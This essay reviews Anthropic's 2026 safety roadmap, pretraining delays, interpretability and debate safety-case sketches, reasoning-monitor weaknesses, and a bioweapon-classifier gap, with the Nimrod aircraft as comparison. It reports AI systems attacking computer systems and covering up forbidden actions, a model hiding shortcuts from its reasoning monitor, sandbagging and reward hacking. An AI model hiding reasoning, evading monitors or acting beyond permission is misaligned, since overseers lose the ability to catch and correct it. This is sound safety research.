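The company's plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new requirement of version 3.0. Anthropic calls the entries "public goals" that it will openly grade, rather than hard commitments. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Staff, the board and the Trust see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed, changed or retired. The table shows how the goals set by April 2026 stood on October 19, 2026, when Anthropic last updated the list.

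| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no further goal set |
| First phase of a trial of extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 |
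| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Built |
| Alignment checks, including interpretability | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired October 19 |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
| Central records of AI development, analysed by AI | January 1, 2027 | Pending |
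| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Pending; scope widened in October |

Automated red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It called this a research problem and was only moderately confident of succeeding. It then compared its automated system with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, using eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

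Anthropic set something close to a performance standard for this goal eight months in advance and published figures against it, but it designed and judged the comparison itself. The result measures how well Anthropic can find weaknesses, which helps staff fix them but does not show how many remain.

Anthropic can complete a goal without delivering much, as it did with data retention. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised to report on the problem and then either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It finished the report on time and announced that it would not set a new goal. Anthropic said that a major project to improve retention for certain future models was under way and would move forward through other internal processes. That may be true, but the project no longer has a public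 deadline.

Anthropic postponed the first phase of its security trial so that staff could work on the broader improvements due in July 2027. This looks like a sensible choice between two safety projects. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The original plan also included comparable physical security, but Anthropic reported that it had not focused on this.

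The most ambitious goal due in 2026 was the one on alignment, which concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic would keep the public text up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess whether its models followed it. The assessments had to include useful evidence from interpretability beyond what tests of behaviour could show. Anthropic would also test its assessment methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It had moderate confidence that it could keep the Constitution current and check the training data. It had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not use interpretability but only moderate confidence in those that did, partly because interpretability work might take longer than a model's release schedule allowed.

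Eighteen days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, included evidence from it. This shows that Anthropic uses interpretability regularly, but it did not explain in the update whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which was the harder part of the goal. Anthropic had tested its methods less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped running the training-data check routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught.

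Dropping a check that adds nothing can be good engineering, and Anthropic disclosed its shortfall. But an outsider who gave the company credit for this goal in February would have had to take back some of that credit in October, with no replacement goal to assess.

### Early 2027 and July 2027

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. By then it expects to have achieved most of its goals, and it lists the security research projects, red-teaming, automated attack investigations, policy proposals, comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development, and consistent alignment audits. Some of this work is already complete. The audits remain on the list even though Anthropic has retired the goal that set out what they should include.

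The list omits the broad security improvements, which Anthropic describes as a major hardening of its internal systems against attempts to compromise its models or their training. The company aims to achieve a "strong majority" of them by July 1, 2027. If automated research arrives in January 2027, Anthropic could have models capable of it for about six months before this work is due. Those models would be especially valuable to a thief, and the policy recommends much stronger security for them.

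Anthropic may still be prepared despite these two dates. Early 2027 is the earliest time it considers plausible, not its central forecast, and many of the improvements may arrive before July. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to the goal, which may make the deadline harder to meet but the result more useful. Still, a model assessment completed in early 2027 could give credit only for the improvements already working by then.

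### What public goals can and cannot do

Anthropic's first argument for public goals is that they act as a "forcing function" within the company. Safeguards such as comprehensive monitoring need work from many departments, and a published date gives managers a reason to cooperate when other projects compete for staff. Anthropic cites ASL-3 as proof that this works, but that evidence is better explained by requirements than by public goals. By Anthropic's own account, its earlier policy made staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. A team that cannot launch its product without a classifier has a much stronger reason to finish the classifier than a team that would only have to report a missed goal.

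The argument from candour is stronger. Williams and Freund would rather see a company drop a pledge openly than keep it in name only. They warn that relying on the pledge's escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also find the Roadmap more informative than the old ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic never clearly defined, because readers can judge whether its specific near-term goals are realistic.

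Competition may help too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish their own roadmaps. A rival could copy a specific goal, such as automated red-teaming, more easily than a promise to define something later.

However, Anthropic chooses the goals, decides whether it has met them, and can retire them. The record contains no sign that Anthropic hid a failure, and the company voluntarily disclosed several. But it ended with no public goal for data retention or alignment, the two cases where the outcome was hardest to measure. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap, which would have cost relatively little and made it more accountable.

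Mowshowitz considers the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". His main complaint is that nothing in it has to happen before a release, so Anthropic can deploy a model whether or not it meets its goals. He also objects that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own safety argument, and he would not trust other developers to judge theirs. He thinks the plans for automated research address theft and misuse but not the central danger, a gain in capability too rapid for anyone to control the result.

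MIRI's 2025 essay predates the Roadmap, but two of its criticisms still apply. MIRI noted that Anthropic had already deleted its 2023 commitment to prepare for a pause, which makes stopping harder if a safeguard is late. It also doubted that developers could produce working safeguards for complex AI agents within months or years, and asked them to publish estimates of how reliable their mitigations are and how much residual risk they would accept. The Roadmap partly meets the first request, since Anthropic stated how confident it is of completing several goals. But Anthropic did not estimate how much each goal would reduce the risk, which a reviewer needs to know to decide how much credit a completed goal deserves.

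### The delays of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

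*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted the six-week pause mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

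In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Both decisions require the safeguard to be in place before the activity goes ahead, which the 2023 policy had also required but version 3.0 no longer did. They also show that Anthropic would accept some of the competitive disadvantage it had cited as a reason for dropping its pause commitment.

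The hold on releases is more like a gate than the training delay is, because it ends when the filters improve. Its strength depends on how much they must improve and who decides. The training delay has a minimum length and is expected to end in January. If training starts then whether or not security has reached the higher standard, the delay will have been a waiting period, which is useful but weaker than a gate.

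In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but had serious disagreements with it. Lifland thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

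Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Unlike the training delay, which happens once, this wait applies to every new model. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days.

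Both responses judge Anthropic's measures by how much time the world gains, but gaining time is only part of a gate's purpose. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. But a January start would come about six months before the Roadmap's deadline for the broad security improvements.

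## Safety cases that depend on future interpretability and monitoring

Isolated test environments and tighter data-centre security are engineering projects that a company with enough money and staff can usually finish, even if late. Other promised safeguards depend on research that may not succeed. Anthropic's retired Roadmap goal on alignment partly depended on such research, because it called for interpretability evidence that behavioural tests could not supply. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Anthropic and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published sketches of safety cases that rest on such research. A sketch outlines the argument a developer could make if the research succeeded.

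### What a developer would have to show

Developers train AI models instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot look up the reason for an answer in the code. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), explained how researchers had begun to find such reasons by examining the inside of a model. A model represents more concepts than it has artificial neurons, so most neurons help represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers can use a technique called dictionary learning to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. They can also trace how one feature activates another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which leads the model to "Austin".

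To argue that a model is not planning sabotage, a developer has to show that such a plan would appear among the features it can read. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent at most. They might find a harmful plan in that 3 per cent, but if they found none, they would still know very little about the rest.

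Monitoring a model's reasoning is simpler. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers already use monitors, often other models, to read these steps for signs of bad intent. In a safety case, developers would have to show that a model cannot carry out a seriously harmful plan without writing down enough of it for the monitor to notice, and that this will still be true after the next round of training.

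### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, outlined three ways to argue that a highly capable model would not sabotage its developer's work. One relied on interpretability, one on restrictions that would contain even a hostile model, and one on the incentives that training gives a model. Grosse published the sketches on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog with many disclaimers, including that they were not an official plan and that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". They are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has dropped the ASL-4 standards they were meant to help meet.

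Under the interpretability sketch, staff would use dictionary learning to look for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and then monitor them while the model was in use. According to the rule quoted in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, if these features activated more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company, Anthropic would discontinue the model and go back to a weaker one. Few promised safeguards come with such a definite consequence, but "a handful" is too vague to serve as a performance standard.

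The sketch depends on researchers finding these features, and Goldowsky-Dill noticed a difficulty. The features must almost never activate in ordinary use, or the rule would shut the model down, but the automated method for working out what a feature means needs examples of it activating. Researchers could get examples by training a model to misbehave, but they would then have to show that a model that became hostile by itself would use the same features. If they cannot find the right features, the alarm will not go off even if the model is dangerous.

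The argument also depends on the list of features being complete. A model that could pursue a harmful plan through unlabelled features would pass the check, and the developer could not distinguish this from a clean result. Finally, the argument depends on Anthropic withdrawing a valuable product because an experimental instrument gave a few warnings. If its managers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, the danger would remain even though it had been detected.

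### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem. Developers usually train a model by rewarding good answers, but people may be unable to judge a more capable model's answers. In a debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in what the first one claims. In the version the paper considers, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a claim small enough for a human, or a model that imitates human judges, to assess. Training then rewards both systems according to the outcome, so that, if the method works, honesty is the best strategy for each.

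The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person roughly 5 to 15 days. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, for example through faked results. To argue that the agent is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

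- training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible
- an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases
- continued training during use keeps that fraction small
- the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers

To illustrate the last claim with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1 per cent of them, or about ten, are bad. If successful sabotage needs 50 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it in one run, but if it needs only five, the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as it could, because they cannot reliably tell which mistakes the judges would miss.

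They also give a more general version, in which total harm grows no faster than a constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most harm that any single decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. If the company uses the agent for four times as many decisions, the first term only doubles, but the second quadruples. Over a long period, safety therefore depends on making ε′ very small, which is what debate training is supposed to do. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the bound is too large to show that the agent is safe. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably rules out using the argument for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

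The argument had many open premises when they published it in May 2025:

| Premise | Evidence in 2025 | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not hold back good strategies during training | No known way to show this | Training may have left dishonest behaviour untouched |
| Ordinary training can find the best strategies in a realistic time | Weak evidence from much simpler games | The promise of honesty applies to an agent that nobody can produce |
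| Neither side can win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A new debate method, not yet published | Training can reward false answers |
| Small changes in the estimated probabilities do not alter the result | None | The new method gives no answer, which is safe but may be useless |
| Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Proposals for trial debates | The agent can learn to exploit the mistakes |
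| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Theoretical reasons, with known exceptions | The agent could win by changing the meaning of a word between steps |
| Separate runs cannot work together | The resets, which an agent might interfere with | Small errors could add up to sabotage over many runs |

Some of these failures would make others worse. For instance, if the judges are systematically wrong, encouraging the agent to try every strategy could make it better at fooling them. If any premise failed, the developer would lose its reason for believing the agent is honest, though this would not prove the agent dangerous. Strong evidence for the other premises could not compensate, because the argument needs all four.

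Buhl and colleagues hope that a developer could build a decent safety case from flawed arguments by combining this one with independent ones, based on tests of behaviour or on the model's internal workings. But these arguments may not be very independent. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that showing an agent is not holding back will require new methods of looking inside models, so the debate sketch seems to depend on progress in interpretability too. They judged their argument "not strong with current techniques".

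### Forecasts and progress

In April 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compared this to a brain scan, and expected such scans to be a key part of how developers test and deploy models at ASL-4.

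Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, the brain scan might come at least three years after the models for which it was most needed. He called this a race and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked. Even if Anthropic met its 2027 goal, it might be unable to complete a safety case, because a method that detects most problems might miss rare, deliberate sabotage.

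Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped to found the field, became more pessimistic. Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with him by summarising Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One obstacle is that a researcher who finds no feature for deception cannot tell whether the model is honest or the search was incomplete.

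In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chose specific problems that matter for safety and measured its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar move by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3. That team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

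Much of the new work responds to misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, which had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability can help to answer. In the experiment Amodei described in 2025, by contrast, one team had deliberately planted a flaw in a model for other teams to find.

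Researchers have also built detectors for particular kinds of misbehaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a good score. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model works. Reward hacking is common, so researchers can collect plenty of examples of it, but they would lack examples of the rare features in Grosse's sketch. A developer could use such probes to argue that it would catch a known kind of cheating, but the probes would not help show that the model has no other harmful plans.

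Interpretability progressed a good deal in those 20 months, but mostly not towards the complete inspection that Grosse's sketch requires. Four weeks before the start of 2027, Lindsey was still writing that it was urgent to improve and evaluate these techniques. Anthropic may yet meet its goal if "by 2027" includes all of that year. But a reviewer who had lowered a risk estimate in April 2025 because of the goal would have been relying all that time on a tool that did not exist.

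### When monitoring gets weaker

Training can damage reasoning monitoring, even though this monitoring already works to some extent and so looks safer for a safety case to rely on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes an accident of this kind. During a training run, the company mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

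Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but part of the change was that the model had become less willing to mention what it was doing. Google has a rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. It broke the rule by accident, and to its credit it published the figures and gave the accident as an example of why it has the rule. The rule is sensible, but a safety case based on monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on the company never breaking it by mistake.

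Monitoring can also get worse without anyone making a mistake. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey cites both results as reasons to worry that developers will become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. If more capable models generally need to write out less of their reasoning, this safeguard will weaken as models become more dangerous.

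A reviewer could miss the change if the monitor is tested only on plans that the model has written down. The chance of catching a harmful plan is roughly the chance that the model writes it down multiplied by the chance that the monitor then flags it. If both are 90 per cent, the monitor catches 81 per cent of harmful plans and misses 19 per cent. If a new model writes down only 60 per cent of its harmful plans, the monitor catches 54 per cent and misses 46 per cent, more than twice as many. Its score on the test would still be 90 per cent.

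A developer therefore has to measure both how openly each new model reasons and how well the monitor reads that reasoning. Credit for the monitor should apply only to the model the developer tested it with, and should lapse after further training until someone repeats the test. Lindsey proposes responding to the decline by improving and deploying methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. This may well be the right research priority, but a safety case that switched to these methods would replace a weakening safeguard with one that has less of a track record.

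### The use and misuse of a sketch

UK AISI defends sketches by arguing that nobody can yet write full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than today's. It says experience with weaker models helps but is not enough, and that sketches could become its "building blocks" for full safety cases. Buhl and colleagues left blanks in their diagram where they had no evidence, and marked the objections that could defeat the evidence they had. They listed five areas for further research, from better debate methods to the problem of agents that hold back. Their work on the sketch formed the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

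Publishing a sketch also lets other people correct it. Goldowsky-Dill found a missing step in the interpretability sketch. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, the sketch about containing a hostile model called for test situations that the model could not tell apart from real use. A commenter argued that the test would work even if the situations were visibly fake. If that is right, researchers do not need to solve the hard problem of making the situations that realistic.

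Somebody might wrongly treat the outline as a finished safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise alignment safety cases in general for starting too late, and they compare AI models with aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and passing flight tests without a crash is only part of the argument for its safety. They think AI researchers have concentrated too much on the testing stage, in which a developer looks for problems in a finished model and treats finding none as grounds for release.

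They also found a published template for an AI safety case that went straight from a claim to the evidence, without an argument for why the evidence was good enough. A busy reader could easily overlook such a gap in a diagram, including the one in the debate sketch. The sketch's blank spaces are easy to see, but its most serious gap is less visible. Buhl and colleagues named the evidence they wanted, a guarantee that the agent is not holding back, but did not know how to get it, and that part of the diagram would look complete without the accompanying text.

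Both sketches carry warnings plain enough that a careful reader is unlikely to mistake either for a finished safety case. Feakins and colleagues accept that researchers in this field are not trying to produce rubber stamps. A safety case also goes through a process that a sketch does not. In their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues explained that a developer typically prepares a safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and the decision-makers then receive it. The danger is that a company under pressure to release a model might later take the outline and fill the gaps with whatever evidence it has.

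That pressure could be strong. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, which collects expert opinions, concludes that comprehensive safety cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* estimates a less than 20 per cent chance that companies would succeed in making such cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts. It also considers it unlikely that any company would hold back solely because it lacked one. These are only judgements, but they describe the circumstances in which an unfinished argument would be most tempting.

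Sketches may also misdirect research. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had published sketches but had never prepared a complete case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Its closest attempt was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) recounts that the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. Working on a real model revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The traditional approach, with separate arguments about a model's capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it, did not suit current models. Researchers who spent years filling the gaps in a sketch might find that its structure did not fit the model their company was about to release.

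Developers could discover such a mismatch earlier if they built the safety case alongside the system, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. They describe the hazard log, in which safety engineers record known hazards and can assign someone to deal with each. A developer could keep a similar log of the open premises in a safety case, giving each a person responsible, a performance standard and the decision that must wait for it. The missing guarantee in the debate sketch would then appear in the log as unresolved at the time of release.

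Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that better engineering practice would not be enough, because anyone who applies those researchers' methods to highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. A hazard log can keep these problems visible to the people deciding on a release, but only research can solve them.

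## Safety reviews that missed absent safeguards: the Nimrod aircraft and Anthropic's classifiers

A hazard log makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, recorded many hazards that nobody had finished assessing, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway. In its first Risk Report, by contrast, Anthropic overlooked a group of systems that were running without its classifiers against biological weapons misuse.

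### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

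The ministry had paid the defence company BAE Systems to produce most of the safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Much of the work was finding old design data and other historical documents, which Haddon-Cave called an "archaeological" exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* contrasts this with fresh analysis.

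The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said the aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. Fuel could have touched pipes at 400 degrees at any time. From the late 1990s the RAF also flew its ageing Nimrods more intensively, which made their earlier record a poorer guide to the risk.

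BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". For many of them it offered only a vague recommendation of "further work". This is the weakest form of promised mitigation, because it has no performance standard, no deadline and nobody responsible. The safety case still gave credit for this work, although nobody had done it. An unclassified hazard also has no risk estimate, so anyone who concludes that the whole aircraft is acceptably safe must assume that the unestimated risks are small.

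The ministry and QinetiQ could have discovered this by asking how many hazards were still open. The executive summary says they were instead lulled into a false sense of security. According to Human Factors 101, the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and Haddon-Cave complained that it had "outsourced its thinking".

Unfinished work was only part of the problem. Air Commodore George Baber, who led the ministry's project team, told the inquest that a mistake in the hazard assessment had kept the team from identifying the fire risk. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known what they learned later. His evidence appears in a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. An auditor who followed up only the open items might have missed the hazard that destroyed XV230, because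 finding it required checking the engineering judgements as well as the paperwork. The Review called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

### The rules for Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses the Nimrod problem by requiring each Risk Report to list the mitigations already in place separately from future plans. The company must publish a report every three to six months and discuss how effective the mitigations were on the report's coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic may add more recent information but does not guarantee that it is complete.

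The policy also requires Anthropic to track noteworthy deviations from the practices it described, even temporary ones, and explain what they mean for the level of risk. This includes mitigations that a report said were coming shortly, so Anthropic must at least disclose that it missed such a promise. But it generally does so in the next Risk Report, which may be months away, and it can report only the deviations it has noticed.

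Outside review is compulsory in only two cases. Anthropic must obtain a full review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research *and* the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions. It must also arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A separate check, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

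METR examined the February 2026 report's section on automated research, although this review was not compulsory. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. However, METR did not review the chapters on biological weapons, which contained the report's most serious omission.

### Eleven months without classifiers

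Anthropic introduced its biological weapons classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, apparently delivering a promised safeguard on time. But from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic judged many of those vendors' checks inadequate.

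A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Staff who reviewed the classifiers' alarms therefore received none from these platforms, and could easily have concluded that nobody was misusing the models. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written on the platforms during the 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tested the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

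Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is plausible, but it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help estimate that number.

The company also corrected its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons that already exist, from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The correction was right even though staff found no misuse, because a risk rating should reflect what could have happened while the safeguard was missing. Anthropic also changed its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but attributed that change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

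The February report had not treated the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so the rule about listing implemented mitigations did not help. The classifiers were implemented, and no open item recorded where they were missing. A reader of the Nimrod safety case, by contrast, could have counted the unfinished hazards.

Anthropic (2025) had given one small clue in its October pilot report on sabotage, which mentioned that its screening for misuse such as bioweapons development was "deployed heavily but not universally on internal traffic". The remark was not about contractors, and misuse by people was outside the report's scope. Still, an auditor who asked which places lacked screening might have found the platforms months earlier.

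In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of a second failure on the same platforms, which it had not detected itself. A few contractors had used models they were not supposed to have, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was exposed for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

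Anthropic wrote that the classifier gap made it more likely that it had similar problems elsewhere that it did not know about. This should affect how much credit reviewers give its other safeguards, at least until somebody has checked where they run. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable, so it would be unfair to conclude that its coverage is worse than theirs. Mowshowitz, who was initially sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong and that the company had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose.

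### Reviewing the pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) received much closer scrutiny. It concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. An internal team, represented by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and METR each reviewed the work, and both had access to evidence that the public did not see.

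The report relied mainly on evidence up to August 20, 2025, when the main draft went to the reviewers. Edits continued until October 26, but they clarified the situation as it had been, "rather than introducing new safeguards". If the edits had included improvements made during the review, METR would have been assessing different safeguards from those in the draft.

Anthropic listed ten ideas for improvement in an appendix called "Potential New Mitigations". One was to monitor most internal use of AI agents automatically. Anthropic estimated that this might cut the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also intervene. Another was to extend automated review of code changes, which was already under way. Neither project contributed to the rating.

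The report also gave figures for the monitoring that existed. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an automated monitor checked 10 per cent of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one early test, the monitor caught half of the artificial attacks, and its false alarm rate on internal traffic was around 0.1 per cent. These figures are modest, but a reviewer can see from them how much activity the safeguard covers and how much it misses.

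METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider can find an error in a careful document. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

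The problem later recurred. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of written reasoning to the training reward, affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A correct answer to METR's question about one model might not have been correct for the next.

METR's first draft raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final version raised three significant and nine minor. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctively", without writing anything that a monitor could catch. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was low. The internal team also agreed with the risk level, though both teams questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

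METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had done only one interview when it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information, but made no changes.

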